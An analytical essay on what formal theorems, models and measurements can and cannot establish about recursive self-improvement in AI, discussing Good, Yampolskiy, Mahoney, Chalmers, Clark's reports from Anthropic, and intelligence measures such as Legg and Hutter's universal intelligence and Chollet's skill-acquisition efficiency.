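# What formal analyses of recursive self-improvement can and cannot prove

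## Recursive self-improvement and the ideas needed to analyse it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system gets better at improving itself, not only at its tasks. The idea is almost as old as research on artificial intelligence. For most of that time nobody had a system to try it on, so people could only reason about how far it could go, mostly in prose, sometimes in equations, and in a few cases by proving theorems about idealised programs.

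In one of those theorems, Matt Mahoney modelled a program that repeatedly rewrites itself, and proved that a certain measure of the program's content can grow only with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, took this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. That conclusion seems to conflict with AI companies' reports that AI now does much of their development work. For example, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cite Anthropic's claim that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

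They can if they concern different things, and there is some reason to suspect they do. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of definitions, which vary a lot. Jack Clark of Anthropic uses two: a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor without help, and a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Mahoney's program fits neither description very well, since it runs alone, with no laboratory around it. Whether his theorem counts against either kind of RSI depends on what its terms mean, most of which come from the theory of computation.

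### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument that began the discussion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is a paper that many writers date to 1965, the copyright year of the volume that printed it. It runs as follows. Suppose that people build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which makes the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. (Good attached a proviso that many quotations drop: the machine has to be docile enough.)

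Given Good's supposition, the step from the first machine to a better one is hard to fault, but an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose each machine improves on the last by half the previous gain. If the first gain is 1 unit, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good requires, but there is no explosion. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes alongside Good, was more explicit that an explosion depends on further conditions. He thought that automata building other automata would degenerate below some critical size, and that above it the process could become explosive if properly arranged.

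### Three levels of change

Whether the gains shrink depends on what changes when a program changes itself. Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels, both in the long paper and in a conference version, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015).

In self-modification, a program rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. The code looks different, but the underlying algorithm is the same. Programmers use the technique to protect software from reverse engineering, and virus writers use it to hide viruses from detection software.

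In self-improvement, the program does get better at something. An optimising compiler is an example. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can feed it its own source code. In Yampolskiy's hypothetical example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. If these are gains in speed, the first two passes multiply the speed by 1.20 × 1.03 = 1.236, and the compiler ends up about a quarter faster than it began, with no further gains from repeating the process.

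The process stalls because the new compiler, although it runs faster, applies the same list of optimisations as before, and the first pass has already applied most of them to the compiler's own code. Nothing in the loop adds to that list, so the compiler gets better at compiling without getting better at finding ways to improve compilers.

RSI would require each version to be better than the last at producing the next one, so that the system, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better". A compiler would qualify if it invented optimisations that its programmers had not thought of and then used them to find more. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has will run better, but to qualify it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Yampolskiy cites a real attempt by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming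 (a method that breeds and selects programs) to itself, to evolve better methods of genetic programming. Yampolskiy credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for RSI, but writes in the same paper that no working RSI software was known to exist. Both statements can be true only if an algorithm designed for RSI can fall well short of sustained self-improvement.

Every recursively self-improving system improves itself, and every system that improves itself modifies itself, but neither statement holds in reverse. So showing that a system improves itself does not show that it does so recursively.

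Yampolskiy also reports an expectation that a true RSI system would escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. It seems better to keep this out of the definition. A system could become steadily better at improving itself while the difficulty of finding further improvements grew even faster. Its self-improvement would be recursive but would still slow down. The dispute is about how these two effects balance, which a definition cannot settle.

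### Turing machines

Proving something about all programs requires a definition of "program" that does not depend on any particular kind of computer. Alan Turing gave one in 1936–7, and theorists still use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with a tape that is infinite in one direction and divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a single symbol. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states and scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol completely determine what it does next.

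The machine can then write a symbol in the square, move one square left or right, change state, or halt. A program is a table that lists the action for every combination of state and symbol. For example, a machine that adds one to a row of tally marks needs only two rules: it moves right if the square holds a mark, and it writes a mark and halts if the square is blank.

Such a machine is impractical for serious work, but given enough tape and time it can carry out any algorithm that an ordinary computer can. Theorists can measure its running time as a whole number of steps. A machine's program is its table of rules, which is a finite list of symbols, so it can be written on another machine's tape as data. A machine can therefore read and run another machine's program (theorists call a machine that can do this for every program "universal"), and it can also print a program. A program that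 writes its own successor is then a machine whose output is another machine's table of rules.

The Turing machine is a simple model, but it leaves out features of real computers. Its tape never runs out, its hardware never gets faster, and it has no outside world unless the theorist adds one.

### Algorithmic complexity

A program written as a string of symbols has a length, and program lengths can be used to measure how much information an object contains. The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) begins its account with a long row of 1s, which a short program can print, as it can a million zeros.

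A short program can print a million zeros by repeating "print 0" a million times. One million takes 20 binary digits to write, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. Doubling the output to two million zeros adds one bit to the program. In general, n zeros have a complexity of at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant.

If a million flips of a fair coin are recorded as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the resulting string can print it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each program prints at most one string, so only a small share of strings can have a much shorter program. Grünwald and Vitányi state that the share of n-bit strings with complexity below n − k is less than 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 20, fewer than one in a million of the possible sequences has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. For nearly all of them,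 the shortest program is essentially an instruction to print the flips, followed by the flips themselves.

A short program can generate any number of digits of π, so the first million digits have very low complexity, even though they look as patternless as coin flips.

A string's complexity, the length of its shortest program, depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant. For example, suppose we have the shortest Java program for a string and a translator, written in LISP, that runs Java programs. Putting the translator in front of the Java program gives a LISP program for the same string. This program is longer only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. Claims about how complexity grows are therefore meaningful, but saying that a single object has a complexity of exactly 5,000 bits means little unless the language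 is specified.

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general. If one could, somebody could write a search program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The search program would consist of the supposed calculator, a loop and the number one billion. If it is shorter than a billion bits, it has printed a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, replacing the billion with a large enough number restores the contradiction. People can still find an upper limit on a string's complexity by compressing it with a program such as gzip and adding the length of the output to the length of the program that unpacks it. But this cannot show that no shorter description exists.

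This bears on self-improvement because a program that prints its successor is also a description of that successor. Mahoney (2008) made this connection before he had his theorem. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, he argued that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own.

### What O(log n) means

Mahoney's limit has the form O(log n), where n is the number of versions of the program. The base-2 logarithm of n is the number of times one must double 1 to reach n. It is about 10 for a thousand, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. In logarithmic growth, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying n by the same factor. A quantity f(n) is O(log n) if there is a constant c such that f(n) ≤ c log n for every n beyond some point.

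How slow that is depends on how long a step takes. Suppose a quantity equals log₂ n after n versions of a system. With one new version a day, the quantity reaches 10 in under three years but takes nearly 2,900 years to reach 20. With a new version every microsecond, it reaches 20 in about one second and 40 in about thirteen days. Plotted against n, the curve is the same in both cases.

O(log n) gives only an upper limit on growth, so a quantity that never grows is also O(log n). The notation also leaves out the constant c, which Yampolskiy warns can matter a good deal in practice. If c is 1,000, the limit of 1,000 × log₂ n stays above n until n reaches roughly 13,700, so until that version the bound would not rule out even a steady gain of one unit per version.

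### Theorems, models and experiments

A model is a simplified version of the thing under study, and whoever builds it has to choose what to include. In his message, for example, Mahoney wanted a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent, and he excluded two easy cases: agents that change at random while an outside fitness function selects among them, and agents that receive outside information about how to improve. Both exclusions are reasonable if the question is what a system can do unaided, but they also leave out much of what happens when a company uses an AI system to build the next one.

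A theorem is a statement proved from the definitions and assumptions of a model. It is certain within the model, but it holds outside the model only as far as the assumptions do, and the proof does not show how far that is. This is why the term "conditional theorem" is useful. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued by mathematical induction that if one AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, the process leads after enough generations to superintelligence. Yampolskiy notes that the proof assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Someone who doubts the conclusion can challenge that assumption without finding a mistake in the induction.

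Some theorems are weaker but harder to dispute. An existence proof, for example, shows that something is possible by giving one instance of it. It doesn't show whether that instance is fast, useful or typical.

An experiment runs something and records what happens, so it can reveal effects that no modeller thought to include, but it covers only the cases that somebody tried. Wang (2018) combines a model, a theorem and an experiment. The model treats an RSI system as a sequence of programs in which each program generates the next, the theorem establishes that computable systems of this kind exist, and a simulation measures how long the procedure takes to find the best program. That time grew with the logarithm of the number of candidate programs. Because the logarithm here describes search time rather than the gain from the search, its slow growth helps the self-improver.

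## Deciding which claim is to be proved

In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that the "mere possibility" of recursively self-improving software was unproven. In the same part of the paper, where he draws his conclusion from Mahoney's theorem, he refers to the "theoretical possibility of RSI systems". The two remarks are probably consistent, because a program with the right property can exist in a mathematical model even if nobody can build a useful one, and "possible" can refer to either. Other people who ask whether RSI is possible mean something stronger, such as that it would go on forever or be fast. At least five claims need to be separated, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

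### Five claims and what would support them

The weakest claim is that a self-improver can exist in a formal model. A researcher proves this by defining a self-improving program and then either constructing one that fits the definition or proving that one exists, as Wang did for his own definition in 2018. Experiments can't refute such a proof, so a critic has to find a mistake in it or argue that the definition is uninteresting.

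The claim that an actual system improves itself is empirical, and a single instance is enough to support it if somebody measures the system before and after on the same tasks. Even an optimising compiler that speeds itself up meets this standard.

Showing that a system improves its ability to improve is harder. One example would again be enough, but it requires a different measurement. Suppose version 5 of a system does its tasks better than version 1. To test whether it is also better at making improvements, one could give both versions the same program to improve, with the same time and computing budget, and compare how much each improves it. If version 5 does no better than version 1 on this test, the system has improved without any recursion.

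No instance or measurement can establish that improvement continues without limit, since every record of improvement is finite. A theorem can establish this, but only for a model. For physical machines, the claim is probably false if taken literally. Yampolskiy lists several physical limits on computation, including the speed of light and quantum noise, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point. Most people care about whether improvement would continue well past human ability, and even this is risky to infer from a trend. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at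 around 11 billion by 2100.

The final claim is that self-improvement proceeds at a given speed. This needs a measurement in calendar time, because a theorem about steps doesn't fix how long a step takes. The rate matters a great deal, even among exponential curves. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty.

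One can also accept unlimited improvement and still expect it to be slow. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, concluded that a machine could in principle improve itself without limit, but thought this would take a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than others had imagined.

### Theorems without systems, and systems without theorems

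A theorem can be true even if no real system meets its definitions. Theorems about Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, describe a program that searches for a proof that a rewrite of its own code would be an improvement, and makes the rewrite when it finds one. Yampolskiy describes this kind of exhaustive search as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was struck by how far the implementation lagged behind the theory.

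A process can also work before anyone has a theory of it. Cells had been copying themselves for billions of years before von Neumann worked out how a machine could do it. Hall points out that no engineered manufacturing system can reproduce itself, so someone who had seen only factories might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible, but cells prove that it is possible. Evolution also took place before Darwin had a theory of it, and even he didn't understand genes. Similarly, a laboratory could have a system that improves itself without having a good account of why it works.

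If a system does what an impossibility theorem rules out, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that system, which must violate one of the theorem's assumptions. If no such system has been found, that shows much less, especially if few people have tried to build one or if their tools were poor.

Yampolskiy expected the debate to continue until somebody found a "fundamental unsurmountable obstacle" to RSI or demonstrated a "proof by existence". That seems right for the claim that a real system can improve its own ability to improve, but not for claims about limits and speed. In the same paper he leaves open whether a system could make infinitely many improvements, and whether the process would take seconds or years. A working example would not show whether improvement could continue forever, and it would show only how fast that one system had improved while it was observed.

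### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers tries to prove that one successful step leads to superintelligence. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The induction starts from AI+. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be a person, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The argument then has three premises:

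1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, then AIₙ₊₁ will exist too, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

"Defeaters" are anything that stops a system from using its abilities to build another, such as a war, a shortage of energy, or a decision not to build it. If the premises hold, AI₁ leads to AI₂, AI₂ leads to AI₃, and the series reaches AI++.

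Premise 1 is true by definition, but premise 2 is harder to establish. At the start we know only that AI₀ built something better than itself by δ, and it is not obvious why AI₁ should be able to do the same. Chalmers assumes that if one system is significantly more intelligent than another (by at least δ), it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any the other can create. AI₀'s best possible creation is at least as intelligent as AI₁, since AI₀ created AI₁. Because AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, its best creation, AI₂, is more intelligent than AI₀'s best by at least δ, and therefore more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning applied to AI₂ gives AI₃.

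Chalmers calls this assumption, that design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence, the proportionality thesis, and he says it is the most crucial one in the argument. He suggests that δ could be a ratio and that AI++ could mean some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes that multiple in 49 generations, so improvement doesn't have to continue forever for the argument to work. But Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations there are. The logic is valid in both cases, which differ only in whether the thesis holds.

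Drew McDermott, one of the commentators, objected that ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude this, because each step has to be at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but I think McDermott's objection still applies to premise 2. If real gains shrink, then at some point no system that qualifies as AIₙ₊₁ will appear, and the premise is false.

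Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed little on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but a single case can't show that the advantage would persist over dozens of generations. Against the thesis, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. These figures show how quickly a problem can get harder for researchers whose abilities stay about the same. They don't refute the thesis, which concerns researchers who improve as they go, but they do show the growing difficulty their improvement would have to overcome.

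A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the intelligence explosion argument. Suppose we teach someone to surpass all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, and Chalmers suggests the argument fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design may differ from teaching in this respect, but somebody has to show that it does. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on this proportionality thesis.

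Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G be some measurable ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. Suppose that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on. If the first system has 1.1 times our G, it can build one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on, so G explodes. Any other ability H that rises with G, such as scientific reasoning, will explode too. This version makes it clearer that one would have to measure both G and G′ and check whether H really rises with G, but it still assumes proportionality. He also concedes that if the original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one.

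### An attempted proof of impossibility

Yampolskiy tried to prove the opposite result by contradiction. Let R₁ be a program that cannot solve a certain problem. Suppose that R₁ modifies its own code and can then solve it. R₁ made the modification itself, so the modification could count as part of R₁'s way of solving the problem. R₁ could then solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. So R₁ can't make any modification that would let it solve the problem. Informally, an agent that could produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as that agent. Mahoney had listed much the same argument in his 2008 message.

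The proof fails because "cannot solve" changes its meaning halfway through. At the start, it naturally means "cannot solve now, with its present code and within a given time". Suppose a compiler needs 11 minutes to compile a large program, so it cannot do the job in ten. It then compiles itself, becomes 20% faster, and finishes in a little over nine minutes. This does not contradict the original statement, which was about the old version and is still true of it.

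The proof reaches a contradiction only if "cannot solve" means "can never solve, even after any modification it might make to itself". On that reading the proof is valid, but it assumes its conclusion, that the program will never come to solve the problem. Some problems can't be solved by any program, but the proof gives no reason to think that the problems people care about are among them. The same reasoning would also rule out learning, since a child who can't solve quadratic equations today but studies until she can would count as having been able to solve them all along.

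If R₁ writes a better program R₂ without outside help and then runs it, running R₂ is part of R₁'s own computation. Given unlimited time and memory, R₁ can therefore compute whatever its descendants compute. Self-improvement can still change how much time and memory an answer takes, which is what matters for most purposes, because an answer that would take ten billion years becomes useful if it takes ten minutes instead.

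Selmer Bringsjord, another of Chalmers's commentators, relied on the sounder theorem that a machine limited to what Turing machines can compute can't, from its own resources, produce a machine that computes more. He concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within the same computational class despite differing enormously in intelligence, so a superintelligent system might not have to leave that class either. Bringsjord's mathematics is correct, but his argument wrongly equates intelligence with computational class.

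### Mahoney's question and the bootstrap fallacy

In June 2008 Mahoney asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents raise their own intelligence without an outside fitness test. This is a narrower question than whether recursive self-improvement is possible. The difficulty is the evaluator, which decides whether a changed system is better than the old one. One of Mahoney's reasons for doubt was that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200. But he also noted that evolution used only about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits, and he inferred that people are not too limited to understand their own code.

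Mahoney ended by asking why anyone should believe that humans are on the threshold of RSI if no such model exists. That is a fair question for someone who claims to have a proof, but it is weaker as an argument against RSI, since people also lacked a model of self-reproduction for a long time.

Hall reports that other critics in AI and cognitive science went further, calling the notion of a machine improving itself without bound the "bootstrap fallacy." Their main evidence was that for half a century researchers had built learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled. They usually cited Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, even though these two programs had come closest to the kind of learning that people wanted. Critics also argued that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, and that humans don't experience runaway self-improvement either. A more theoretical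 argument was that a learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but that stronger assumptions narrow the range of things it can learn.

Hall replies that these arguments generalise from brains and programs below some threshold to all possible ones. He thinks the scientific community is a counterexample. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and can get stuck in a mistaken approach. The community keeps what its members learn, and other members can try different assumptions until some fit. Hall argues that if we can build a machine with human-level intelligence, we can build one that emulates the whole community.

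The reply shows that the word "fallacy" is unjustified, because fifty years of stalled programs can't show that every program must stall. Hall's own conclusion, that unlimited learning is possible and that we have at least one example, goes beyond his evidence in the same way. Science has progressed rapidly for a few centuries, but that doesn't show that it can progress without limit, just as past growth in world population didn't show that population could grow without limit. Science has also drawn on experiments, new instruments and a growing number of scientists, so it isn't an example of a system improving itself without outside input.

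### What has happened since 2015

Neither of the events that Yampolskiy was waiting for has clearly happened. As for obstacles, even Thorstad, who thinks the singularity hypothesis is false, says his reasons for doubt don't make it physically impossible. The most direct claim that RSI exists comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in *Import AI 460* (2026) that there was evidence that "prosaic" RSI had started at the company.

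Clark distinguishes prosaic from maximalist RSI by which system is improving. In prosaic RSI, it is a whole laboratory, including its people. Yampolskiy discussed such mixed teams in 2015 and called the process indirect recursive improvement. He was reluctant to call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves do not get any better. In maximalist RSI, the improving system is the AI alone, and the process would be fully recursive only if the successor were also better at designing AI systems.

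Clark's main evidence for prosaic RSI is an eightfold increase in the amount of code merged at Anthropic in 2026. His heading gives the baseline as 2024 but his text says 2021 to 2024, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Research may not have sped up in proportion to the merged code, and a single jump in productivity doesn't show compounding, which would require evidence that each gain made the next one come sooner. Clark does say that the trend began in 2025 and accelerated in 2026, as it would if gains were compounding, but hiring more engineers or buying more computers could produce the same pattern. He says that his evidence is not conclusive and that AI systems have not yet shown the creativity to come up with paradigm-shifting ideas.

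For maximalist RSI there is only a forecast, not a theorem, an instance or a measurement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30%. Clark works for a company with a stake in the outcome.

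Clark doesn't always use the term in the same way. In *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 report that Cunningham quotes, he and Marina Favaro reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they write, "We are not there yet". That same month, Clark also wrote that one kind of RSI had probably begun. The two statements are consistent because the evidence from Anthropic's code is about the laboratory, not an AI system working alone.

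## Choosing a measure of intelligence for the theorem

A theorem about how fast intelligence grows needs a measure of intelligence. Chalmers could let his G stand for any measurable ability because he was arguing only about the form of the process. Deriving a rate or a limit requires choosing a specific measure, and the result holds only for that measure.

Most people who worry about RSI care about practical intelligence, the ability to reach real goals in real environments with limited time, data and computation. That description doesn't define a numerical measure, because it leaves open which goals count, how much each one counts, and how long a system may take. No agreed formal definition settles these choices. If one system answers well after an hour and another answers passably within a second, for example, which one is better depends on the deadline.

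Choosing a measure is fairly easy for a program with a single job. Yampolskiy notes that such a program improves if it makes fewer errors, gets closer to the best solution, or uses less time or memory. Improvement in general-purpose software is harder to measure because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. He suggests IQ-style tests for machines as an approximate measure, as long as the results correlate well with g, the common factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on many tests.

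IQ is an awkward measure for a theorem about growth in intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ score gives a person's standing relative to a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. They add that a computer could score respectably using special routines for common question types and be nearly useless at everything else. Number puzzles are informative about a child because children who solve them tend to do well at other things too. Nobody has shown that this correlation holds for an arbitrary program, let alone one that rewrites itself to raise its score.

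### Chess and poker

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems if one is better at chess and the other at poker. If we use a weighted average of their scores, the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.4 at poker, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If chess has a weight of 0.7 and poker 0.3, A's total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and B's is 0.56. If the weights are swapped, B leads by 0.64 to 0.55. The two agents tie when chess has 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%.

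If a program rewrites itself from A into B, whether it has improved depends on how much weight the measure gives to each game, and playing more chess or poker won't determine what those weights should be.

Yampolskiy concludes that "No change is strictly an improvement" and that every change trades a gain in some areas for a loss in others. That conclusion is too strong for a short list of tasks. An agent C that scores 0.9 at chess and 0.7 at poker is at least as good as A and B at both games, and it beats each of them under any weighting that gives both games positive weight.

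His statement does hold if the list contains every environment that a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that over this class no policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) can be at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If a challenger does better than an existing policy in one environment, the two policies must at some point choose different actions. A computer could simulate another environment that leads both policies to that point, and from then on gives full reward for the existing policy's choice and nothing for any other. This environment therefore belongs to the class, and the challenger does worse in it.

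If a system must improve in every possible environment to count as improved, then no system ever will. But an environment designed only to penalize one challenger should count for less than chess, so a measure that covers all environments needs a principled way to weight them.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure is the best-known attempt to supply those weights. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each round, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing two earns 25 cents. If the coins are biased, an intelligent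 agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every such environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat purely as a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
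- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, in bits, on a fixed universal Turing machine called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

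There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns scores well when simple environments have most of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

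The formula ranks some agents as one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner scores higher if it keeps a table of which action has yielded the best reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

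Υ is an odd measure of growth, though, because no agent can score above 1. The weights add up to at most 1, and no environment gives a total reward above 1. If a program improved itself forever, its gains in Υ would therefore have to shrink towards zero. That slowdown would come from the scale, and a different scale could remove it, so it doesn't show that self-improvement itself must slow down.

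Υ doesn't measure speed either. The agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves after a second. Legg and Hutter left out resource limits deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right as a point about the word "intelligence". But much of what a program can gain by rewriting itself is speed, and a rewrite that made it a thousand times faster without changing its choices would leave Υ unchanged.

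Υ cannot be computed exactly because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", so turning it into a practical test takes extra work. A test could generate random programs that describe environments, run the agent in each, and combine the results. It could also replace K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Either way, the result is an estimate from a finite sample.

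Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they draw an analogy with randomness. If people defined randomness as passing a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal and accept that tests fall short of it. This is reasonable for a theorem, since a proof can use quantities that nobody can compute. It becomes a problem when someone wants to check whether a particular system has reached the level of intelligence that the theorem concerns.

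### The choice of reference machine

Switching to another reference machine changes complexities by at most a constant, so claims about growth still hold. But complexity appears in an exponent in Υ, so a 10-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. The change can also differ from one environment to the next.

Very small differences in description length can change a ranking. Suppose that chess and poker are the only two environments, and that on one machine the shortest description of chess is one bit shorter than that of poker. Chess then has two thirds of the weight, and A scores higher than B. On another machine, the shortest description of poker is one bit shorter, so chess has one third of the weight and B scores higher. A self-improver that turns A into B has become less intelligent as measured with the first machine and more intelligent as measured with the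 second.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the choice of reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. Suppose an agent's first action in some environment leads either to full reward forever or to none, and the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that takes the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001. If AIXI, built for a different machine, takes the unrewarded action, it ends up near the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine puts it arbitrarily close to the top.

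These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt was to find a stable average over all universal machines, each simulating the others, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can translate to and from some standard machine with a short program, but then one has to choose the standard machine. Requiring short translations also doesn't exclude much bias. One of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI expect so little reward from deviating from a chosen policy that it follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one.

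A theorem about Υ can still be valid, because a mathematician can fix the reference machine at the start and prove what follows. But "more intelligent" in the conclusion then means "more intelligent under this machine's weights", and anyone who applies the theorem to an actual system has to explain why those weights are the right ones.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

An agent can earn a high reward because its designers told it what to do, or because it worked that out itself, and Υ makes no distinction. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from this difference. He argues that skill is a product of intelligence, and that developers can buy skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how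 much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from its training. In symbols:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here ω is the value someone places on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, P(C) is its probability, and the sum runs over all such courses. P stands for priors, the share of the solution the system already contained, and E for experience, the relevant new information it took in during training. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples provides. Chollet defines these last three using algorithmic complexity, so his formula can't be computed exactly either, and he says that in practice one would use an approximation.

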